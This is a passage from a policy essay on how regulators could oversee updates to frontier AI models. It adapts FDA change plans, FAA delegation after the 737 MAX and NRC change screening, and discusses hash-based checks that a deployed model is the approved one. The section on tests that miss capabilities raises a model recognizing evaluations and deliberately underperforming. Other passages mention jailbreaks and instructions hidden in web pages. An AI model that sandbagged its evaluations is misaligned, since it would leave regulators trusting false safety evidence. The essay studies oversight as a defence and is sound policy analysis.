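A change can fall outside a plan because the plan doesn't list it or because the company didn't follow the protocol. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan listed this change, but the company has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission. An unlisted change falls under the ordinary rules, which may require no filing if the change is minor. A company that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court injunction.

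Another example is closer to the problem with frontier models. A company retrains a hospital monitor's software to better detect when a patient becomes unstable. Detection doesn't improve, but the software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this ability but must make a new submission because the plan included no tests for it.

In that example, the FDA learns of the new ability because the company wants to change the device's stated uses. An AI developer could leave a new skill out of its advertising, and customers would still find it. A plan for a frontier model would therefore have to depend on what the model can do, regardless of what the developer claims.

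### The nearest equivalents in AI proposals

No frontier licensing proposal appears to adopt a full plan of this kind. The Ada Lovelace Institute came closest when it borrowed from device regulation the idea of listing planned modifications, but a list is only the first of the plan's three parts. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers "avoid large jumps" in the capabilities of the models they train and deploy. A plan could turn that advice into a limit on each update, though they don't suggest this.

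The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems such as medical software, though not for general-purpose models as such. A provider normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it doesn't need one for changes it defined and documented at the first assessment. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, so a provider might describe its planned changes very broadly.

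Companies' own safety frameworks also set thresholds in advance, but the companies can change them. *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces the changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which shows that Anthropic revised its risk thresholds in March, June and July 2026. Anthropic mostly explains the revisions as better matching its understanding of the threats, and they may well be improvements. Under a device-style plan, though, it would need the regulator's consent before applying a new threshold.

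### A constructed plan for the imagined model

The following plan is a construction, and its numbers are illustrative. It starts from the imagined model as the regulator first approved it.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Training that strengthens refusals of dangerous requests; routine retraining on ordinary subjects; edits to the unlocked part of the system prompt; tools that can't reach the internet, run code or act on other systems |
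| Added compute | At most 1.5 × 10^24 operations per update and 7.5 × 10^24 in total (1 and 5 percent of the original training) |
| Capability tests | On every test of a dangerous skill, a rise of less than 5 percentage points over the approved version |
| Safeguard tests | No loss beyond a very small tolerance in any category of severe harm |
| Cumulative drift | Comparison with both the approved version and the last release; expiry of the plan after six months |
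| Rollback | Return to a safe earlier configuration within four hours |
| Notice | Report to the regulator on the day of release, with all test results |

The compute ceiling limits how much retraining can happen between reviews. Even a small amount of training can do damage, so an update below the ceiling must also pass the other tests.

The capability tests would require an AI developer to show that dangerous skill hasn't risen much, whereas a device maker such as IMVARIA has to show that useful performance hasn't fallen much. In both cases, the unfavourable end of the result's margin of error should have to meet the pass mark, because a test with few questions can easily miss a real change.

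Suppose the cyberattack test has 400 tasks. The new version solves 20 tasks that the approved version couldn't, and fails 12 that the approved version solved. That is a net rise of eight tasks, or 2 percentage points. The standard error of the change is

√(20 + 12 − 8²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points.

The true rise is below 2 + 1.645 × 1.4 ≈ 4.3 points with one-sided 95 percent confidence, so the update passes. With only 100 tasks, the same proportions would give an upper limit of about 6.6 points and the update would fail, so the developer would have a reason to run a larger test.

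The safeguard rule needs a tolerance because no test can prove that a safeguard hasn't weakened at all. If testers made 3,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and every one failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That figure applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. The rule should also apply to each category of request separately, so that a gain in blocking fraud can't offset a loss in blocking requests about biological weapons.

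Developers must be able to roll back an update because the regulator would check it only after its release. The FDA suggests that device makers consider criteria for returning to a previous version. Rolling back an update that fixed a jailbreak would make the jailbreak work again, so the developer would need to prepare a restricted version in advance.

The notice rule requires more than device regulation does. A device maker produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but mostly keeps it in its own records. An AI regulator would need to see the results promptly, because developers update their models often. The regulator could rerun some of the tests and suspend the plan if the updated model failed them. The company would then need fresh approval for each later update, but the approved model could stay on the market. Suspending the plan is therefore a much more credible penalty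 than revoking a company-wide licence.

### How the plan limits cumulative drift

Comparing each new version with the approved version stops small losses from accumulating. If successive versions of Fibresolve each lost five points of sensitivity, each might pass a comparison with its predecessor, but the second would fail a comparison with the approved version.

Comparing an update with the last release reveals a different fault. Suppose one update halves the number of successful attacks on the safeguards and the next returns it to the original level. The second update is no worse than the approved version, but customers would lose protection that the first gave them. The developer should have to explain the loss and, for severe harms, restore the protection before release.

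The statute also limits predicate creep, the drift of devices through a chain of comparisons. A company that seeks clearance by comparison with an earlier device must use the version that existed before any changes made under a plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Under the constructed plan, the approved version would likewise remain the baseline until the regulator had fully evaluated a newer one. After six months, the developer would have to submit its current version for that evaluation or return to seeking approval for each change.

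The AI regulator should depart from the FDA's approach at renewal. When a company submits a later plan, the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine whether changes made under an earlier one were adequate. A language model's behaviours are hard to separate, so a renewal should involve testing the whole model again, including skills that no individual update was supposed to affect.

A measure of overall change could help show where to look. The two versions of Fibresolve gave the same answer for 96.7 percent of the patients. A developer could compare two language models' answers to a fixed set of prompts, although the wording of harmless answers varies between runs. An unusual amount of disagreement would justify further tests, but not automatic rejection.

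### The five test updates under the constructed plan

| Test update | Within the plan? | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak repair | Yes, if it stays under the compute ceiling and passes the tests | Releases it and reports the same day |
| 2. Extra training in cyber skills | No | Applies for fresh approval |
| 3. Web access and code execution | No | Applies for approval of the model with these tools |
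| 4. Publication of the weights | No | Applies for separate approval |
| 5. New system prompt | Yes, unless it weakens a locked safeguard | Runs automated safeguard tests and reports the edit in a daily log |

The plan should let the developer release a jailbreak fix after the automated tests and finish the slower expert tests later. Routine retraining is less urgent, so the plan should require both sets of tests before release.

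The plan doesn't permit training in a dangerous skill, so it rules out the extra cyber training. Even if the developer described it as routine retraining, its 2 × 10^25 operations would be more than 13 times the compute limit for one update. If the developer split the training into 14 rounds, the total limit would stop the work after five full rounds. If the training worked as intended, the model would probably fail the capability tests even earlier.

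Once the regulator had approved web access and code execution, it could amend the plan to let the developer add similar tools. A plan of this kind could never cover publishing the weights, because the developer could not roll back the model afterward.

The system prompt would have a locked part, containing the instructions the approval depended on, and an unlocked part for tone, formatting and similar matters. As with drug warnings, the developer could strengthen the locked part immediately but would need approval to weaken it. The tests would still run after edits to the unlocked part, because an instruction such as "be as helpful as possible" might make the model less likely to follow a safeguard elsewhere in the prompt.

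### A plan without a narrow intended use

A device plan can cover only changes that keep the device within its intended use. Fibresolve addresses one medical question, and the FDA warned in its summary of the original decision that the device cannot be used to infer whether particular radiological features are present. People use a general-purpose model, by contrast, for thousands of purposes, many of which the developer never considered. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes a device plan as "not blanket permission" for new intended uses or unrestricted model replacement. A plan that allowed open-ended retraining of a frontier model would come close to permitting both.

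A safety regulator can set the boundary of pre-approved changes by risk. It doesn't need to predict every use if it can list the dangerous skills that mustn't increase, the safeguards that mustn't weaken and the kinds of access that mustn't widen. An update that only made the model better at poetry would then count as harmless under the law, even if nobody had planned the improvement.

Advance approval works only for dangers that the plan's tests cover. If researchers discovered a new kind of misuse in the third month of the plan, the original tests wouldn't cover it, so the regulator would need the power to add tests during the plan, at least for later updates. Companies would lose some of the certainty that makes a plan attractive, but they would still know most of the tests in advance.

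### Capabilities that the tests miss

Testers may miss a capability, such as one that users later find through better prompting. More troubling, the model could recognize a test and deliberately underperform. Anderljung and colleagues recommend training methods that guard against models being "situationally aware and deceptive". If a model were deceptive in this way, a test that found no sign of a skill would be weak evidence that the model lacked it.

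Defenders of a plan can answer that the original approval depends on similar tests and so has the same weakness. The plan adds only the risk that a fairly small change creates or uncovers something new, and limits on compute and access would contain some of that risk even if every capability test were wrong. But this answer is incomplete, because a little fine-tuning can sometimes expose a skill that the original training produced and the safeguards concealed. Evaluators should therefore sometimes fine-tune a copy of the updated model, as Salvador recommends before an open-source release.

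Repeated testing on the same data creates another problem. IMVARIA tested its second version on the same patients whose results had supported the first authorization. This makes the two versions directly comparable, but a company that did it for 20 versions would gradually learn which changes suited those patients. An AI developer could similarly learn to pass a fixed test, even if it never trained on the questions.

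A developer could also pass by chance if it tried often enough. Suppose a version whose cyber skills have risen by exactly the forbidden amount has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the developer made 20 such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The developer should therefore have to report every failed attempt. The FDA similarly recommends that a company repeat a failed test only if the cause of the failure turns out to be unrelated to the plan.

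A regulator could also keep some of its test questions secret and replace them every few months. To keep the scores comparable, it would have to run the approved version on the new questions too, so the developer would need to preserve that version for as long as the plan lasted. These precautions make the capability tests useful for rejecting bad updates, but a pass still isn't strong enough evidence to justify removing the limits on compute, tools or access.

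### Permitted steps that add up

The limits on total compute and total score changes address steady drift in one direction, but they are less effective against changes that are harmless separately and dangerous together. For example, giving the approved model a tool that searches a company's documents might add little risk, and so might retraining the model to plan better. With both changes, the model might find and combine sensitive information that it couldn't have used before.

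The impact assessment is the natural place to consider such combinations, but a developer can't test every possible one. Ten optional changes give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, including the unchanged model. It is more practical to test only the combination that customers will receive, and to test again whenever it changes.

Some drift would still go undetected because no test measured it. The six-month expiry limits how long it could continue, and the regulator should be able to bring the review forward if the notices show that scores are rising quickly.

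Approving repairs, prompt edits and simple tools in advance is fairly easy to defend against these objections, because these changes either add protection or have effects that a regulator can limit. Routine retraining is much harder to defend, because the developer can describe in the plan what it trains the model to do but not everything the model will learn. A cautious regulator could leave routine retraining out of the first plans, then allow it with a low limit on compute once full reviews had shown how often small updates had unexpected effects.

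## Delegating update decisions to licensed developers

For changes that are hard to describe in advance, such as routine retraining, a regulator can instead choose who will judge each one. American aviation and nuclear regulators both do this. The FAA authorizes a group of a manufacturer's employees to make decisions on the agency's behalf. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets a power plant's operator alter the plant without prior approval unless the change meets any of eight written criteria.

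### How an aircraft maker's staff decide for the FAA

Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company performs specified functions that it would otherwise ask the FAA to perform. For example, an aircraft maker may approve design changes to its own products, according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*.

1. The company applies. It lists the functions it wants, shows that it has the staff, facilities and experience, and submits a procedures manual.
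2. If the FAA approves the manual and sees a need for the delegation, it may issue a letter of designation.
3. The company sets up an ODA unit of at least two people, with a qualified administrator and staff who have the expertise to judge compliance.
4. The unit examines a design change, decides whether it meets the FAA's requirements and issues the approval. It may perform only the functions in the manual. If the FAA has reserved a finding for itself, the unit must wait for that finding.
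5. The company keeps the data behind each approval for as long as the authorization lasts. It also monitors service problems and must tell the FAA about any condition that might make a product unsafe.
6. The FAA may inspect the company's facilities and records at any time, and may suspend or end the authorization "for any reason".

The company pays the unit's members, but they answer to the FAA when doing delegated work, as the law firm Adams and Reese explains in *Organization Designation Authorization*. For an entirely new design, the FAA still reviews the unit's data and issues the type certificate itself. The company must give the members enough authority to do the job and keep other duties from interfering with it. If a reorganization might affect the unit's ability to perform a function, the members must stop performing it until the FAA approves the change.

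In a 2025 order, the FAA planned to rely more on organizations and less on individual designees because organizations are easier to manage, according to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025).

### The flight-control software of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was itself an update, the twelfth derivative of the 737, and the FAA approved the first version on March 8, 2017 by amending an existing certificate, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

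Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. During development, the company extended the program to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of about 0.6. The program acted on readings from a single sensor. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

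The timing of the change explains much of what the FAA missed. Boeing expanded MCAS after it and the FAA had divided the certification work between 2012 and 2014, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the expansion, but key certification staff did not. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that Boeing never submitted certification documents on the modifications. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general, who concluded that the company had failed to report "the scope and potential safety impacts" of the changes.

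Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the aircraft's certification to Boeing. By 2016, Boeing's share had reached 87 percent and included the flight-control plans that contained MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing's engineers were therefore judging a system that had become much more powerful since the FAA first considered it.

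The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in it had still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The process dealt poorly with new systems added to old aircraft, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. The structure of Boeing's ODA also did not ensure that its members were independent enough, AINonline reported. FAA engineers had trouble balancing their oversight of Boeing with their own certification work.

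It is hard to say how much delegation was to blame. If the FAA had kept responsibility for approving the flight controls, its engineers would have been more likely to ask what had changed, but they would still have depended on Boeing for an accurate description. Delegation was supposed to solve that problem by giving the decision to people close to the design. It failed here because nobody made sure that everyone relying on the old description learned what others knew about the changes.

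A regulator that takes back a delegated decision can still depend on the company for evidence. When Boeing redesigned the MCAS software, the FAA made the compliance findings itself instead of delegating them, according to HSToday. The FAA finished in November 2020. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots would react to an MCAS failure.

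### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). The Act required the FAA to convene an expert panel to review the companies that hold ODAs for large airliners. The panel included representatives of pilots' and engineers' unions and staff from NASA and the FAA. It could inspect unredacted records and interview employees. After reading the panel's findings, the FAA could limit, suspend or end a company's authorization, and could require specific corrections before reinstating it.

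The FAA must now approve the members of each unit and appoint safety advisers to communicate with them throughout certification, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. Before the Act, a company could largely choose the people who judged its designs.

The Act also protects unit members from their managers by banning undue pressure on them and barring companies from giving them conflicting work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a member's delegated work can personally face a civil penalty under the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*. A manager who wants a quick approval has more to fear from a personal penalty than from a fine on the company.

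Manufacturers must also run a confidential system through which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal, and send the FAA a summary at least twice a year. In response to MCAS, the Act bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical design feature until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will respond if the feature fails. Routine tasks are exempt from this restriction.

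### How a nuclear plant screens its own changes

The operator of an American nuclear plant works from a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that might happen, and the evidence that its safety equipment would handle them. Under 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator screens a proposed change in three steps.

First, the operator asks whether the change affects a function described in the safety report, the way staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. If not, it isn't a "change" under the rule. Second, the operator checks the technical specifications, which are limits written into the licence. If the change would require different limits, the operator needs a licence amendment. Third, the operator compares the change with eight criteria. If the change meets any of them, the operator must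 get an amendment before making it. Otherwise, the operator can go ahead.

The table lists each criterion with a hypothetical AI version. In the AI versions, "approved assessment" means the safety assessment on which the regulator based its approval.

| | 10 CFR 50.59 asks whether the change would | An AI version would ask whether the update would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent | Make a harm in the approved assessment more than minimally more likely |
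| 2 | Make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely | Make a safeguard more than minimally more likely to fail |
| 3 | Make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse | Let a misuse already assessed do more than minimally greater damage |
| 4 | Make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse | Let a failed safeguard do more than minimally greater damage |
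| 5 | Create the possibility of a new type of accident | Create a type of harm that the assessment did not cover |
| 6 | Create a malfunction with a new result | Let a safeguard fail with a result that the assessment did not cover |
| 7 | Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Exceed or alter a fixed limit on a dangerous capability or on access to the weights |
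| 8 | Depart from an evaluation method in the safety report | Replace or weaken an approved test |

For each change made without an amendment, the operator must write down why none of the criteria applied. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. That interval would be far too long for an AI developer that released a new version every two weeks.

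The rule lets small increases in risk accumulate, a weakness that would matter more for AI. It treats the safety report as including changes the operator has already made, so each new change is compared with the current plant. Suppose an AI regulator treated a 10 percent rise in a safeguard's failure rate as minimal. Twelve successive updates, each raising the rate by exactly 10 percent, would multiply the original rate by about 3.1 (1.1^12) without any of them needing approval. An AI version would need a fixed baseline, like the one in the constructed change plan.

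"More than minimal" is also easier to judge for a reactor than for an AI model. Engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes letting operators use calculated risk figures, such as the frequency of core damage, to show that an increase is minimal, but only if the NRC has already accepted the operator's risk model for another purpose. No comparable model exists for the chance that a retrained language model will help someone attack a power grid, so an AI developer would have to use test scores as a rough substitute.

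The NRC wrote the current criteria in 1999 because nuclear operators had interpreted the earlier ones differently and applied them inconsistently, even though their engineers knew the plants well. AI companies would probably do the same with a new rule, so a regulator should publish examples early.

The eighth criterion is the most useful for AI, because a company that could change both its model and its tests could make almost any update look safe. NRC staff took the view in 1997 that a comparison is valid only if the operator uses the same method to analyse the plant before and after the change. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could add harder tests freely, but it would need the regulator's consent before dropping a test on biological weapons or changing how it scored the answers.

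The proposed NRC rule would relax this criterion too. An operator could adopt new methods without a separate review if it checked their accuracy under a programme the NRC had approved for that use. This suits methods that operators can check against measurements. For an AI test, a regulator could ask for evidence that experts who try to misuse the model succeed about as often as the test score predicts, because without it the regulator would be relying on the company's confidence in its own tests.

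### The five test updates under the screen

Suppose that the regulator has adopted the AI criteria above and that the licence requires the developer to keep the weights on its own servers.

| Test update | Result of the screen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak repair | Passes, if no other safeguard becomes more than minimally weaker | Developer |
| 2. Extra training in cyber skills | Meets criteria 1 and 3 | Regulator |
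| 3. Web access and code execution | Meets criterion 5 | Regulator |
| 4. Publication of the weights | Breaks a licence condition and meets criterion 7 | Regulator |
| 5. New system prompt | Usually not a "change"; deleting a safeguard meets criterion 2 | Developer for most edits, regulator for the deletion |

The jailbreak repair affects a safeguard, so the developer must evaluate it. If the approved tests show that the other safeguards still work, the developer can release the repair the same day. Even a repair that stops only half of the attacks can qualify, because the criteria cover only changes for the worse and the repaired version is still safer than the one customers are using.

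The developer would have to submit the extra cyber training to the regulator, whatever it called the training. *Certified Safe*, by contrast, treats fine-tuning more leniently if the developer is responding to a threat. The developer also could not argue that better cyberdefence made up for better cyberattack, because the criteria do not allow for offsetting benefits, though the regulator could weigh those benefits when it considered the amendment.

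The rule for the cyber training leaves unclear when the developer would need a license amendment. A nuclear operator needs one before "implementing" a change, which for a reactor means changing equipment or procedures. For a model, implementing could mean starting the training, letting staff use the result or releasing it to customers. If the law required an amendment only before release, the developer's staff could use a much stronger hacking tool while the regulator was still reviewing the application. It would be safer to require the amendment before any training meant to increase a dangerous capability, and before any internal use if the increase is unexpected.

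Web access shows why the fifth criterion is useful. The approved model had no tools, so there was no reason to assess it for instructions hidden in web pages. Adding web access creates that danger even if every existing test score stays the same. But once the regulator had assessed one browser, a second, very similar one might pass the screen.

Most prompt edits would stop at the first step because they affect no safety function. The developer would not write evaluations for them, so the regulator should at least require a list of the changes the developer screened out.

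### An update unit inside an AI developer

The nuclear rule sets criteria but lets the operator choose who applies them. The aviation rules create a unit to apply standards that must be set separately. An AI law could combine the two by having the regulator write the criteria and a designated update unit inside the developer decide whether a change meets them.

The unit would need people who understand dangerous-capability tests, computer security and the product customers use. The regulator should approve each member, as the FAA now does. Engineers would send the unit every change before release, with a description of its purpose and expected effects. The unit would apply the criteria, check the test results, sign a decision and record its reasons. Its members shouldn't be responsible for release dates or sales, because they would then be judging changes their own department wanted to ship.

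Several protections would make it easier for a member to refuse.

- The law would ban pressure on members and fine the managers who applied it.
- The developer could not tie a member's pay to the number or speed of approvals.
- It could not dismiss or reassign a member without first telling the regulator why.
- Each member could contact the regulator directly, without copying in a manager.

Employees outside the unit also need protection, because an engineer may know about a false test result that the unit does not. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger whistleblower protections across the AI industry, and a confidential channel like the one in the 2020 aviation law would be easy to add.

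The regulator should keep some decisions even if the unit is excellent. These include decisions to publish weights, train a model in a dangerous skill, connect it to outside systems for the first time, weaken a safeguard or change an approved test. The MCAS case suggests that the regulator should also take back decisions about any component whose role has grown since it delegated them. Suppose the unit may approve changes to a filter that blocks requests about explosives. If the developer later relies on the same filter to stop cyberattacks, the delegation should lapse until the regulator has reviewed this new use.

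The MCAS case also shows why notice of a change should go to the officials who approved the assumption it affects, and not just to someone at the regulator. If one team had cleared a model on the basis that it couldn't run code, that team would need to hear about a new tool for running code, even if another team had already seen it in a demonstration.

Audits should concentrate on changes that the unit passed, because the regulator will see the others anyway. Small random checks, like small samples of safety tests, can easily miss problems. If the unit had wrongly passed five changes out of 100, a random check of ten would miss all five about 58 percent of the time. The auditors should also choose some cases deliberately, such as every change to the weights, every decision that overruled an engineer's objection and every update that followed a failed test. They should rerun some tests and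 interview the unit's members without managers present.

The regulator should withdraw delegated authority in stages, as the 2020 law allows. If the unit misjudged one type of change, the regulator could take back authority over that type and leave the rest. If a manager had pressured the unit or the developer had concealed a change, the regulator could suspend the whole delegation and restore it after specific corrections. During the suspension, each update would need the regulator's consent, as with a suspended change plan. The FAA can withdraw a delegation "for any reason", which gives it flexibility but could also let an official punish a company for something unrelated to safety. An AI law would do better to list the grounds for withdrawal and allow immediate suspension, with an appeal afterwards.

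### Private regulators

A government can also delegate to an outside organization. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government takes away the licence of any that don't achieve the required results.

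Under this scheme, private regulators would write the rules for updates. One might review each new version, while another might place monitoring software inside the developer and review only unusual changes. If the second method worked as well at half the price, companies would switch to it, without the government having to devise it first.

The government would have difficulty measuring a private regulator's results. It can count minor failures, such as successful jailbreaks, but catastrophes are rare enough that a careless regulator could go years without one. AI companies would have a reason to choose that regulator because it cleared updates quickly. There are also so few frontier developers that a private regulator might depend on one of them for most of its income. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this kind of capture, so officials would still need to understand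 the regulators' methods well enough to notice when they are lenient.

California's SB 813 was originally close to this idea. The 2025 version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, according to an automated summary by BillTrack50. By June 2026, the bill called for a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for auditors to apply, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The version the governor signed on September 9, 2026, includes neither the certification scheme nor the commission.

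The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations. These bodies share a name with the FRONTIER Act's IVOs but have a smaller role. They must have technical expertise and must not be controlled by the company they assess. They may accept payment from that company at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

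The law expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying a model, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the arrangement as voluntary. The main incentive to get an audit is its potential use in court. If someone sues over harm from a model's "development, modification, or use", an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

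The law has no rule on how long an audit stays relevant as the model changes. A developer sued over version 5.3 could point to an audit of version 5.0, and the plaintiff would reply that nobody had audited the later training. That gives the developer some reason to repeat the audit after a large update, though probably not before a small one. The auditor could also examine how the developer classifies its updates, because the law covers audits of internal processes that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53's rule on substantially modified models requires such a process.

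Independence will be hard to arrange even with these safeguards. METR, an organization that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and did part of the work with a model from the same family as the attackers. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an assessor that needs a company's models, staff and computing power depends on that company even if it never accepts a fee.

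### Knowledge and speed, or independence

The people who trained a model know things about an update that an official would need weeks to learn, such as which data they used, which tests gave odd results and what they tried first. A unit inside the company can ask them the same afternoon, so the jailbreak repair could be ready within hours, with a named person responsible for it. Delegation would also free officials to focus on the cyber training and the publication of weights.

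Defenders of delegation can point to aviation's safety record. *Certified Safe*, published in 2024, counted two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the 346 people killed in the MAX crashes, since foreign airlines operated both aircraft. It also reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, so it can't show that delegated design approval is safe in itself.

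The strongest opposition comes from people who don't trust AI companies to judge themselves. On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies," to set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits, and they wanted models examined before companies use them internally as well as before release. Their reasons included that summer's incidents with AI agents and what they described as incomplete disclosure by the companies.

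The signatories didn't mention model updates or delegated approval. An ODA is compatible with their first demand in principle, because the FAA writes the standards and the company's unit only decides whether a design meets them. It fits their second demand badly, because a company's employees are not independent auditors. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modelling AI regulation on the FAA, with mandatory testing by "a qualified third party". The FAA is an awkward example of third-party testing, because it leaves so much of the testing and checking to manufacturers.

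The line between setting a standard and applying it is also less clear in AI than in aviation. An aircraft engineer often has a number to meet, such as the load a wing must bear. An AI engineer might have to decide whether a model's new skill at finding software flaws is "more than minimally" dangerous. Whoever answers that question is partly setting the standard, so a delegated unit would do some of what the signatories want the government to do. Specific criteria would reduce this problem, and a regulator could write them fairly soon for prompt edits and tested repairs. The regulator should keep decisions about changes in dangerous capabilities to itself until it has much better measurements.

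A regulator could also test a developer's unit before delegating decisions to it. For the first few months, the unit would record its decision on each repair, and the regulator would decide the same case without seeing the unit's answer. If they disagreed, they would find out why before the unit decided anything alone. Fifty cases without a disagreement would still be consistent with a true disagreement rate of nearly 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That rate might be acceptable for edits that the developer can reverse in minutes, but it would be far too high for decisions about who may download the weights.

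## Checking that the model in use is the one approved

A regulator, or an update unit inside the company, can judge an update only if somebody reports or notices it, and outsiders usually can't notice one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and programming interfaces of nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model serving customers was the one tested. A regulator with legal powers could learn more, because the study used only public information.

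### How the model in use can differ

A company can change a model's weights without changing its name. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has changed the underlying model several times. Its public changelog records such upgrades, but an approval that identified the model only by name would also have covered later versions that no regulator had tested. All nine companies also offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version each general name refers to.

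A company may also run several versions at once, with software that chooses which one answers and sometimes chooses the wrong one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A duty to report changes would not have helped during those weeks, because the company didn't know about the faults.

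Compression is harder to notice. A company can make a model cheaper to run by storing each weight with fewer digits, a technique called quantization. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that a compressed version of a large Llama 3 model scored 77.8 percent on a general-knowledge test, against 78.2 percent for the original. The test doesn't measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, so the small difference in scores doesn't show that the change is immaterial.

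Changes to system prompts have also caused trouble. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

A model that differs from the approved one is hardest for outsiders to detect when the company uses it internally. *Certified Safe* warns that a company could copy a model immediately after a supervised training run and let its engineers use the copy. Tests of the public product would not detect this.

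Companies other than the developer may host the approved model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured open-weight models on independently run services and found that a model's name was not enough to identify the service customers got. An approval would therefore need to bind hosts as well as the developer.

### Hashes and signed records

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a different string, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The regulator could record the hash of the approved weights and have the company calculate it again later. Matching hashes show that the files are identical, but different hashes don't show whether the change was a harmless conversion to another file format or something like the extra training in cyber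 skills.

A hash of the weights doesn't cover prompts, tools or filters, so these need their own hashes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a signed public list of approved hashes for a model, its prompt template, its scoring rubric and the software that runs it. An AI regulator could keep a similar list in a national register. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register in which developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year, but hashes would need updating with every release.

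A company could hash the approved file on one computer and serve customers a different model from another. Several proposals address this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The processor hashes the code and weights as they load and signs a report, which an outside verifier compares with the approved list. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses this method to link safety test results to exact hashes of the weights, test code and test data. *KNOX* (2026) links each recorded answer to the weights that produced it. With both methods, a regulator could trace an answer to the test results for the same weights.

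The slowdown from using protected chips looks bearable. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one such chip under heavy load, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it produced per second fell by less than 3 percent, and the wait for the first token rose by 16 percent. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, so its slowdown could be quite different. The regulator would also have to trust the chip maker, and the law would have to require the hardware if companies didn't adopt it voluntarily.

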